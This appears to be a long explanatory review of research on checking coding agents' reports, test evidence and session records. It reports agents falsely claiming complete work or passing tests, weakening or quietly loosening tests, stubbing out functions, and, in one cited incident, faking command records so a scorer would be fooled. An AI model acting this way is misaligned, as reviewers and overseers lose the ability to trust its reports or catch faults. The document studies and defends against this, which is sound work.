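Resolving one of these problems took 4.3 more user turns on average, with a median of three, and one case in ten took about nine or more. The agents' recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, but half the cases took under six. Neither figure includes the time users spent reading or testing between messages, so developers probably spent longer than this. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, against 17.90% in a comparison sample, although some of that dissatisfaction may have been with software that still didn't work.

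To estimate prevalence, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, which yielded 435 usable reports. One author compared each report with everything in the session up to that point, and another verified the labels. The annotator marked a claim unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or if it made a specific assertion that went beyond the record. A missing test alone was not enough. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had two or more. Yang and colleagues do not claim that this rate holds for all of SWE-chat. Their sample favours sessions with good records, and the claims left undecided could include further problems.

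Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to an agent's work. Of these, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of such episodes per user message fell, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose. Agents seem to have improved faster at writing code than at describing it. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and finished tasks more readily than honest reporting, which is harder to score.

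### Descriptions that do not match the diff

In a much larger study, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 closed pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and diff in only 406 of them, or 1.7%.

Nobody could read 23,247 pull requests closely, so a formula gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

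score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the pull request changes the kinds of files that the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part compares the description's wording with the pull request's labelled purpose, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

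The customer import would pass easily. Its description mentions tests, and the diff includes a changed test file. If it gets full marks for file types and task type, it scores at least 0.70, whatever its score for scope. The agent ran only some of the tests, but the formula doesn't measure that.

Gong and colleagues compared the formula with their own labels for 600 pull requests. It found 54.8% of the descriptions they considered misaligned, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct. That is weak, but correcting for it would not bring the result anywhere near 37%:

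406 × 74.2% ÷ 54.8% ≈ 550 pull requests, or 2.4%

This correction is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. Still, it suggests the low figure comes mainly from what the study counted as a mismatch and much less from the formula's mistakes.

Two people classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand into eight types. In the three most common types, the agent described changes that were not in the diff (45.4% of the descriptions), left out significant changes (22.0%), or left in placeholder or boilerplate text (18.8%).

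Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the rest. The merged ones also took longer, at 55.8 hours on average against 16.0. It would be natural to conclude that reviewers caught the false descriptions and refused the changes, but GitHub Copilot complicates that reading. It accounts for 234 of the 406 mismatches, and projects merged only 3.4% of those 234. Without Copilot, the comparison looks quite different:

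Serious mismatch: 107 of 172 merged, or 62%

The rest: about 16,800 of 20,400 merged, or 82%

The gap shrinks from 52 points to about 20. Copilot opens its pull request before finishing the work, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Many of the Copilot cases were therefore probably abandoned drafts whose descriptions included work that was never done, and a maintainer who closed one had not necessarily been misled. However, the link between mismatches and rejection remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

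People write poor descriptions too. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared pull request descriptions with their commit messages and found a median similarity of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. This gives no sign that agents are much worse than people at summarising their own commits, but it doesn't test accuracy, because a description and its commit messages can be similar and both be wrong.

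### Tests in which the researcher knows what happened

In a controlled test, the researcher sets up the repository and logs everything the agent does, so checking the agent's report involves much less guesswork. Some of these tests found very few false reports.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on six small scenarios, three times each. Each repository offered a proper solution and a shortcut that only looked finished. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and then claimed the job was done, while the worst two did so twice. Parikh also compared each final message with the agent's own command log, looking for claims of passing tests when the agent had run none, destructive commands it never mentioned, and edits it hardly described. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these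 things in five of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did.

In its pilot, *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tasks whose tests could not all pass. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs, but with so few runs the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as about 8%. The wording of the instructions affected how it reported failures. When they included the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", all 12 runs reported the failure. Without it, the model declared the task done in four of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem in each of those four reports. Each task also contained one obvious contradiction, which is easier to report than a gap the agent has partly lost track of after three hours.

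Longer and duller work gave the opposite result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's working memory. An agent got credit for a whole file if it saw a single distinctive line of it, yet agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. With false claims and omissions combined, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

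Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the faults the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would know that the review was unfinished. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the scenarios large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so readers should not expect the same rates on ordinary tasks.

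In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents. Both the coding agents and the agents they delivered also claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this.

### Why the rates run from zero to 80%

These studies mostly do not disagree. They count different things, as the customer-import report shows when one applies each study's rule to it.

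| Study | Rate | Would the customer-import report count? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% of 435 reports | Yes, because the agent did not run all the tests |
| Gong and colleagues | 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests | No, if file types and task type match |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% of 16,118 developer objections | Only if the developer noticed and objected |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% of 774 incomplete reviews | Yes, by analogy, because the agent wrote "all" after covering a part |
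| Parikh, log comparison | None for most combinations, five of 18 runs for the worst | No, because the agent ran some tests |
| *Truthgate* | None of 36 runs | Yes, because the agent changed a test without mentioning it |
| Dhuri | 11 of 36 steps for Codex CLI | Only if most of the hidden tests failed |

The measured rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the definition used. A long report has more places for an error, so a rate per report will be higher than a rate per claim. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% excludes every run in which the agent did the whole job. Of all 1,140 runs, 54.6% were misleading, and the agent made an explicit false claim in 35.9%.

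The agents and dates differ too. Pham and Ghaleb report that the agent pull requests in the dataset Gong and colleagues used are from December 2024 to July 2025, and that most came from OpenAI Codex. The SWE-chat sessions are from January to April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses that Tang and colleagues annotated there. Smyth and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The definition also changes each time, so comparing these results by date does not show that agents have become less honest.

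The 37.24% figure is probably the most relevant one for someone reviewing a report from a long session, because it comes from real work and covers every checkable claim in the report. But it is the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim, however minor, so it includes both reports that miscount to-do items and reports that describe a fix that never reached the pull request.

### Training for the appearance of success

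Researchers had a likely explanation for overstated success before agents took on such long tasks. Many language models learn partly from human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters cannot see whether an answer is correct, the model can earn a better rating by seeming correct. Smyth and colleagues cite several studies of this, beginning in 2024. Lang and colleagues found that such training can inflate an evaluator's impression of success when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Hosking and colleagues found that raters judged assertive answers to be more factual even though they were not. Wen and colleagues found that the training can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct.

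A coding agent's grader can be in the same position as those raters. If it reads only the final message, "I reviewed all 40 files" may score higher than "I reviewed 31 of 40 files", and the agent can write the first sentence without reviewing the other nine files. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

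That does not prove that OpenAI's remedy failed, because nobody ran the same test on models without it. Admitting that a task is impossible also differs from admitting to having stopped early on a task that was merely tedious. Smyth and colleagues argue for comparing reports with the full session during evaluation, so that an agent cannot get credit for a claim its own actions contradict. They did not test whether training causes overclaiming.

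### Checking reports automatically

A reviewer with ten pull requests waiting is unlikely to check every sentence of a report against a three-hour log, so Yang and colleagues built a tool, FaithDetector, to do it. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report, compare them with the session up to that point and label each one faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt as evidence. Its instructions draw on the eleven subtypes. As a baseline, the team gave the same model the same records and asked it only to find any unfaithful claims.

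They scored both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Overall score (macro-F1) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The overall score combines precision and recall and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. At these rates, FaithDetector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one in eleven of its alarms is false. One false alarm concerned an agent's claim that running `npm install` had created a file. The file had not existed before, the command succeeded, and it normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

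The result is promising, but Yang and colleagues wrote the categories, labelled the reports and built the detector themselves, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. All the reports came from SWE-chat, so the detector may do worse on a company's private code. They also did not test whether the detector helps reviewers make better decisions. They warn that if developers train agents to pass an imperfect detector, the agents may learn to evade it.

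An earlier attempt on the same collection shows that a language model can judge these claims badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decide whether the logs supported claims that simple rules could not match to an action. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and considered 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of them. They reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the verdicts. A team that adopts such a checker should first try it on some of its own reports.

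Checking a report against the session record also depends on the record being genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their records and tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records showed clear signs of faked commands. *Truthgate* avoids this problem by having the host machine log every file the agent writes and rerun the original tests.

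For the customer import, a good detector would probably flag "All tests pass", and it might flag the first sentence for ignoring simultaneous imports. It could not flag the failed uniqueness rule, because the agent never mentioned it. The reviewer could ask the agent what it had tried and abandoned. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents their questions directly, with the session still loaded, the agents answered 93.6% of them correctly, including many that their reports had left unanswered.

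## Evidence of testing

Evidence of testing is something the reviewer can check without trusting the agent's word, such as a result stored on a server the agent does not control or a command the reviewer can run again. Each kind rules out a different mistake. An agent's answer to a question about its own tests is not evidence in this sense, because the reviewer still has to take the agent's word for it.

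| What the reviewer gets | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that tests pass | Nothing | The agent may have run no tests |
| Pasted test output | Vagueness, since output normally shows how many tests ran | The agent may have edited it or copied it from an earlier revision |
| A CI run on the exact revision | An invented or outdated result | The tests may not reach the change, or the agent may have weakened them |
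| A test that fails before the change and passes after it | A test that would have passed anyway | It covers one situation, often one the agent chose |
| Tests the agent neither wrote nor saw | Tests fitted to the code, or code fitted to the tests | Their author may have misread the task |
| A recording of the running program | Parts that pass separately but do not work together | It shows one path through the program |
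| The reviewer's own run | A false or selective account by the agent | The reviewer may not think of the situation that fails |

The order is rough, because an agent can stage a recording more easily than pass a test it has never seen. For the customer import, the reviewer has only the first kind. Even pasted output would have helped. For example, output showing "4 passed" in a project with 900 tests would have revealed that the agent had run only a few of them.

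For any non-trivial change to a program's logic, GitHub's review guide tells reviewers to require a new test that fails on the old behaviour. The reviewer checks this by running the test on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the new code, where it should pass. But a test that calls a newly added function will always fail on the old code because the function isn't there, so that failure doesn't show that the function gives the right answer.

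### Old results and partial runs

A test result is out of date if the code changes after the run. For example, the reviewer of the customer import might ask for a clearer error message, and the agent might then push another commit. The reviewer can check for this in a few seconds by comparing the ID of the tested commit with that of the latest commit on the pull request.

A test result can also become outdated when the agent's branch has not changed. Suppose a colleague merges a feature that lets customers have no e-mail address. The agent's change and the colleague's each pass their tests separately, but together they make the import treat every customer without an address as a duplicate of the first one. Running the tests again on the combined code would catch this if a test imports two such customers.

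Even a complete test run on the right revision may not execute the changed lines. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured coverage, the share of lines that tests execute, for the lines that agents added in merged pull requests. In 213 Java pull requests, the projects' existing tests executed 61.5% of those lines. In 1,664 Python pull requests, the tests executed only 27.0% of the added lines, and in 64.8% of these pull requests they executed none. When the tests execute none of the added lines, a pass shows that the covered parts of the project still work, but it is no evidence about the new code.

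The agents' own tests often failed to raise coverage of the new code. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agent's tests raised coverage of the new lines in 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. Existing tests already fully covered some of the Java changes. Most of the Python pull requests without a gain did add tests, but those tests ran other code. Coverage was worst in error handling, where tests missed 81.0% of the Python lines. This matters for the customer import because a version built on the uniqueness rule would have to handle the database's error whenever the database refused a duplicate.

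Dipongkor and colleagues could build only 34 of the 55 Python projects they selected, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Coverage can also overstate how well code is tested, because it counts a line as tested even if no test checks the result. Projects do not seem to require tests before merging. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found largely similar merge rates for agent pull requests with and without tests.

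### Tests written to fit the code

If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the code and the tests, the tests may repeat the misunderstanding. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a language model was given a faulty function and wrote a test requiring the answer "false". When the model was given the correct version, it wrote a test requiring "true". The first test passes on the faulty code and would fail if someone fixed the code.

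A test can lose most of its value when a model writes it after seeing faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), fault detection fell to 14% when models wrote the tests after faulty code, significantly below the rate for tests written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), when models were shown a faulty program, an average of only 2.98% of their tests failed on it and passed on the repaired version. A description of the intended behaviour helps, but tests can still miss most faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with such a description and inputs known to trigger the faults.

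Full coding agents do this too, though less often than those figures might suggest. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 sessions in which Codex wrote tests for existing projects. In 75 of them (11.1%), the finished tests contained a badly chosen expected result. In some, the agent recognised that the program was behaving wrongly but wrote a test that required the wrong behaviour. In others, it loosened a check so far that passing it showed nothing useful. In 55.7% of the sessions, there was no record of the agent measuring coverage, so it had evidence that its tests passed but not of which code they missed.

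The remedy is to get the tests from someone who has not seen the code. A developer can write them before the agent starts, or a second agent can write them from the task description alone. Dhuri wrote his hidden tests from the task text before any run, fixed them so that he could not adjust them later, and stored them where the agents couldn't read them. With these tests, he found that Codex CLI's code was failing while its own tests passed. But hidden tests depend on their author's reading of the task. Where Dhuri's rules file conflicted with a task, his tests required the behavior described in the task, so an agent that followed the rule failed. If the person writing hidden tests for the customer import also assumed that one e-mail address means one customer, a change that drops colleagues who share an office address would pass.

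### Weakened and deleted tests

When an agent's change fails a test, the agent can fix the change or alter the test. GitHub's guide warns that some agents remove tests or add `|| true` to the test command, which makes the command report success even when the tests fail. GitHub asks reviewers to look for lowered coverage requirements, tests that the agent has removed, renamed or skipped, and CI steps that no longer run in every case. It treats any such change as a reason to stop until someone explicitly justifies it.

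A small edit to a test can make a pass misleading. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a constructed case in which an agent has to check a programming exercise before it opens to 40,000 students. The reference test originally required the answer 576 for the input 900, but a commit with a bland message had changed this to "576 or 784", and the test passed. One model reported the pass without opening the commit log. Claude Opus 5.5 then took over the job, noticed the loosened check, and still told the person responsible that the tests had not changed. A CI run would have shown the same pass, because CI runs whatever tests the branch contains.

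A reviewer can guard against this by reading changes to test files first and running the old tests on the new code. For the customer import, the old import test would fail, as it would with any correct fix, but the failure would prompt the reviewer to ask the operator about what that test expected.

Little evidence suggests that agents delete tests more than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving agents with 95,759 others from the same 391 Java projects. For changes of equal size, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent was involved, depending on the kind of change. Pull requests involving agents also modified existing tests less often and added new ones more often. Dipongkor and colleagues did find that agents deleted more tests than they added (82 against 31),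 but only in a small group of Java pull requests whose tests had not improved coverage.

The comparison includes only merged pull requests, so it misses any case in which a reviewer saw a deleted test and refused the change. It also doesn't measure whether an edited test became easier to pass. Agents may also leave outdated tests alone if they still pass, because an agent that works through a list of failures has no reason to open a passing test. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues that tested three coding agents. The agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour.

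### Mocked parts

A mock is a stand-in for something the program depends on, such as a database or a payment service. Programmers use mocks because they are fast and always give the same answer. A cloud agent without network access or passwords may have no other way to run a test. The result depends on how closely the mock resembles what it replaces.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched over 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. More mocks do not necessarily mean worse tests, and they did not measure how many faults the tests caught. But for the customer import, a mock could have hidden the failure of the uniqueness rule. Adding the rule to a mock table with two made-up customers and no old duplicates would have succeeded, and the agent would have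 reported that the rule worked.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches mistakes. A program makes one small faulty edit to the code, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and runs the tests. The edit, called a mutant, is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

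Suppose the import converts e-mail addresses to lower case before comparing them. The rewritten test starts with one customer, Ana, in the table. It imports a file containing Ben and then Ana again, and counts the customers afterwards. The old version of the test required three, and the agent changed that to two. Five planted faults give these results:

| Planted fault | Customers counted | Result |
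|---|---|---|
| Remove the duplicate check | 3 | Killed |
| Never add anyone | 1 | Killed |
| Reverse the check, so that only duplicates get in | 2 | Survived |
| Stop the whole import at the first duplicate | 2 | Survived |
| Compare addresses without converting them to lower case | 2 | Survived |

Mutation score: 2 killed ÷ 5 planted = 40%

The third fault is the most alarming because the import rejects Ben and adds a second Ana, but the total is still two. A better test, which catches all five mutants, puts Ana first in the file, writes her address in capitals, and requires exactly one Ana and one Ben at the end.

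Agents' tests look good by this measure. Pasternak and colleagues removed the human tests from 240 projects and had three agents write new ones. The agents' suites killed between 72.4% and 81.8% of the mutants on average, compared with 62.5% for the original human suites. The lead shrank on larger projects, where Codex roughly matched the human tests. The team also replaced each function with one that does nothing and counted the tests that still passed. These made up 13.5% of Claude Code's tests, 8.1% of Codex's and 10.7% of the human ones.

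In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker*, Leith (2026) took tests that Claude had written while building a real tool, removed the code change that had come with each test, and checked whether the test then failed. 96.6% of them did, compared with 97.7% in Django and 95.4% in Pandas, two large projects with mainly human-written tests. He also planted small faults in the changed lines. Claude's tests detected 53.2% of these faults, Django's 48.0% and Pandas's 45.0%. So a test that fails without the change and passes with it can still miss about half of the smaller mistakes in the same lines, whoever wrote it. Leith warns that these detection rates have no absolute scale and are useful mainly for comparing similar tests.

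These results seem to conflict with the studies in which tests copied the code's faults. Older models may explain part of the difference, as Leith suggests. More of it is probably due to his two methods, which, like Pasternak's mutation score, treat the present code as correct and measure whether the tests would catch a departure from it. A test that requires the code's wrong answer scores very well by that measure. Agents' tests may therefore protect a project quite well against later mistakes but give much weaker evidence that the current change is right.

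### Two imports at once

A mutation score would not expose the race condition in the customer import, because mutation testing alters existing code and the import's problem is a missing safeguard. Even the improved test, which scored five out of five, runs only one import at a time.

A test for the race condition starts with an empty table and two files that both contain Ana. It pauses the first import after the lookup for her address finds nothing, waits for the second import to reach the same point, and then lets both continue. With the agent's change, both imports add Ana, so the test fails because it requires the table to contain her only once.

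The pause is necessary. If the two imports happen to overlap at the wrong moment in 1% of runs, a test that merely starts both will usually pass. Even 100 repetitions would miss the fault more than a third of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The test also needs a real database, because a mock may not enforce a uniqueness rule. With one, the three tests give these results. The last column applies if someone has cleaned up the old duplicates and the import skips any entry the database rejects.

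| Test | Original code | Agent's change | Uniqueness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old import test (three customers) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Rewritten import test (two customers) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Two simultaneous imports (one Ana) | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The rewritten test's pass is the misleading one. The test fails before the change and passes afterwards, as GitHub's guide recommends, and this is good evidence that a single import now skips a known customer. But it is too weak to support the claim "Duplicate customers are now skipped", because the test passes with or without protection against simultaneous imports.

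### Screenshots, videos and demonstrations

Reviewers may also get screenshots, videos and log references, as they do from Cursor's agents. A log reference is useful when it links a claim to the exact command and its output. If an agent reported "All tests pass" after running only the import tests, the reviewer could follow the reference and see that the command named only those tests.

Unlike a screenshot, a video can show a sequence of events, such as a clerk importing a file twice and the second import adding no new people. This would be strong evidence that the assembled program starts and skips a duplicate, which tests of separate parts can't establish. But the agent chose what to record, and a video of one clerk can't show what happens when two clerks import the file at the same time. Like any other test result, a recording can also become outdated when the code changes, and it usually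 doesn't show which revision was running.

A scripted demonstration lists the commands that produced a result, along with their output. The reviewer can run the same commands on the current revision or change the input, so this kind of evidence comes closest to the reviewer testing the code themselves. The programmer Simon Willison has a tool of this kind, called Showboat, for checking work by hand, according to gu-log, a site that summarises his talks and articles.

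An operator who attaches evidence of testing still has to check the work. Willison, in *Anti-patterns*, tells developers not to open pull requests with agent-written code that they haven't reviewed themselves, because that leaves the real work to their colleagues, who "could have prompted an agent themselves". *Unreviewed AI code anti pattern*, a page of notes on his guide, suggests including implementation comments, screenshots or a demo video to show that the feature works. McQuaid (2026) accepts Willison's rule but thinks that, among coworkers, an explanation of the testing can sometimes replace a review, for example when a script will run only once.

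### The Bun port

In May 2026, the decision whether to merge a change to Bun had to depend on an existing test suite because nobody could read the change in full. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic's Claude Code depends on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. The change added 1,009,272 lines. A reviewer would have had to read about 190 lines a minute to finish them in 11 eight-hour days.

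The tests were unusually well suited to checking the port. They existed before it and were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million checks. The agents could see the tests and worked through the failures until none were left. Passing them is therefore weaker evidence than passing hidden tests, though it would be hard to pass so many checks with special tricks.

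The CI history shows why the exact revision matters. On one of the Linux platforms, all the tests passed for the first time in build 53167, but there were failures again in build 53188. Many other builds showed no failures only because a newer build had cut them short. The last four test runs before build 54202 each had failures on all six platforms. Build 54202 then passed on all six, and Sumner merged the port.

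Besides waiting for that result, he checked that the tests were really running and had not been skipped, and he tried several commands himself. He read the translation guides and the agents' output, and compared much of the new code with the old side by side, but he does not claim to have read every line. Other Claude agents reviewed the changes, and he checked that they were catching differences between the two versions. He caught at least one problem by watching closely, when agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

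Sumner reports that "0 tests" were skipped or deleted, which leaves open whether anyone edited one. At least one test might have needed an edit. It required an error on very deeply nested input, and the Rust version failed it by handling that input successfully.

Sumner was confident enough to merge but not yet to release the new version to everyone. Claude Code began using it on 17 June. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the number of an unreleased Bun version. This confirms that Anthropic shipped the port, but it isn't evidence of how well the port works.

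By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust version. It also counted 128 old bugs that the Rust version fixed. In one regression, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the feature worked in developers' builds but failed for users. Another regression crashed the program on certain text files with an odd number of bytes.

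A third regression lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. The agent had used a placeholder value of 64, labeled as such in a comment, where the old code used up to 2,048. The whole test suite still passed, presumably because no test used that many files. Someone reading the line with the placeholder could have caught the mistake.

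## Readable records of the agent's session

The placeholder in the Bun port was visible in the code, but the diff for the customer import doesn't show that the agent tried a uniqueness rule and dropped it. The reviewer can learn this only from the session record or by asking the agent.

A readable record lets a reviewer answer a specific question quickly and trace the answer to the raw log. Suppose the reviewer asks why the database has no uniqueness rule. The agent tried to add one and the command failed, but the complete log may show this only as one error message among 600 entries. A summary such as "I considered a database rule but chose a simpler approach" takes seconds to read, but it is misleading, and without a link to the log the reviewer can't check it.

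Most readers seem to struggle to follow complete logs. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or nearly so, for runs of up to 19 hours or more. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why, and they typically spent between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of a run. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Giving the raw log to another model has not been reliable either. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models located only a small fraction of the errors in such logs, though newer models may do better.

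### From a changed line to the session

A commit message can end with labelled lines called trailers. Copilot's cloud agent puts the link to its session log in a trailer called `Agent-Logs-Url`, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A reviewer puzzled by a line of code can use Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed it, then follow the link in the commit message. The commit also lists as co-author the person who gave Copilot the task, so the reviewer knows whom to ask what the change was meant to do.

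The link leads to the whole log, so the reviewer still has to find the relevant passage. Access to the log also depends on where the agent worked. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can view a cloud agent's session, but a session on the operator's own computer stays private until the operator shares it. An independent reviewer may therefore have full logs for some pull requests and none for others.

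Entire, a tool that records agent sessions, stores the record in the repository instead. Whenever someone commits during a session, it saves a checkpoint containing the prompts, messages and commands that led to the commit, and adds the checkpoint's ID to the commit message as a trailer. In Entire's *Checkpoints*, the example commit adds a login feature and ends with the line `Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7`. If the agent commits often, a long session can produce many checkpoints, which narrows the search. If the recording started late, the developer can attach the session afterwards.

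These trailers work at the level of a commit. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft of an open format that any vendor can use, links individual lines. A trace record names a revision and lists the ranges of lines that came from each conversation with an agent, and it can also name the model and give the conversation's web address. To look up line 42 of a file, a tool takes three steps:

1. It uses blame to find the revision that last touched line 42.
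2. It finds the trace record for that revision and file.
3. It finds the range that includes line 42 and follows the link to the conversation.

For the customer import, a reviewer could start from the new lines that compare e-mail addresses and find the conversation in which the uniqueness rule failed. But if an agent only deletes code, the reviewer has no line to start from. Cursor also does not specify where to store the records or what to do after a rebase, which rewrites commits and gives them new identifiers. A record that names the old revision may then no longer match any revision. The format includes an optional fingerprint of the lines' content, which can help locate lines that have moved.

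Agent Trace is still new, and it doesn't judge the quality of the code. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules agent among its early supporters. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed it under "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams. A competing draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), combines file attribution and session replay in one format, with separate entries for messages, tool use, reasoning and events. That would give a reviewer's tools more usable information than a link to a conversation.

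### Plans, decisions and timelines

Once the reviewer has reached the session, the arrangement of the record determines which questions they can answer easily.

A comparison of the plan with the outcome lists what the agent was supposed to do beside what it did. AgentGUI, Zhao and colleagues' interface for watching and steering agents, makes this comparison automatically. A language model splits the task into criteria, gathers evidence on each from the session record and the agent's files, and writes an audit that judges each one. In a trial, small models had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient chart. After the agent acted on one audit, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the trial is evidence that an audit catches missing work, but not that it catches wrong work.

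A log of actions doesn't show work that the agent never did. If the plan for the customer import had included "try two imports at once", the reviewer would have seen an empty space next to it and had a reason to ask. But someone has to put the item in the plan, and an agent can follow the plan and still make mistakes. One engineer whom Suh and colleagues interviewed confirmed that an agent had kept to the plan, but later found a coding error that affected the result. The outcomes also have to come from the logged commands, because a final report may just repeat the plan, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found.

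A decision list records each choice, the options the agent rejected and the reasons. Atlas, the research workspace that Suh and colleagues built, draws this list as a tree with the goal at the root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with a reason for each one it ruled out. For the customer import, such a branch might read "Uniqueness rule: ruled out because the table already contains duplicates." A reviewer would notice that the reason is an obstacle someone could remove, not an objection to the rule itself. Atlas's agent works in set phases and describes its options as it goes. If a coding agent tries one thing after another without naming alternatives, there is much less to put in the list.

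Timelines are better for showing the order of events, such as whether the agent ran the tests before or after its last edit. AgentGUI's timeline shows how long the agent spent on each activity. The uniqueness rule would be easy to miss there, because a command that fails in two seconds takes up very little space next to twenty minutes of installation.

### Summaries that open onto the commands

A layered record gives one short line for each step, which the reader can open to see the commands and output beneath it. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) produced lines of this kind for a study of agents that fix bugs, *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*. A language model labelled each step, and people then reviewed and corrected the labels. In one session about a documentation bug, a step was labelled "Present bug report about InheritDocstrings" and,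 two steps later, another was labelled "Formulate initial search strategy and request API calls". The researchers thought the labels made long sessions easier to interpret and check by hand, but they did not measure by how much.

Both labels give the action without its result, which was enough for a study of how agents work. But a reviewer who read "Add uniqueness rule to customer table" would think the table now has that rule, so a label for a reviewer has to include the failure.

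Some products let the reviewer ask questions about the log instead of reading it. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) describes a tool that loads the logs of a cloud agent's work on a pull request, so that the reviewer can ask what changed, what the agent validated and why. This could be the fastest way to get an answer for a reviewer who knows what to ask. But the answer is another model-written summary, so the reviewer should still look at the command it is based on.

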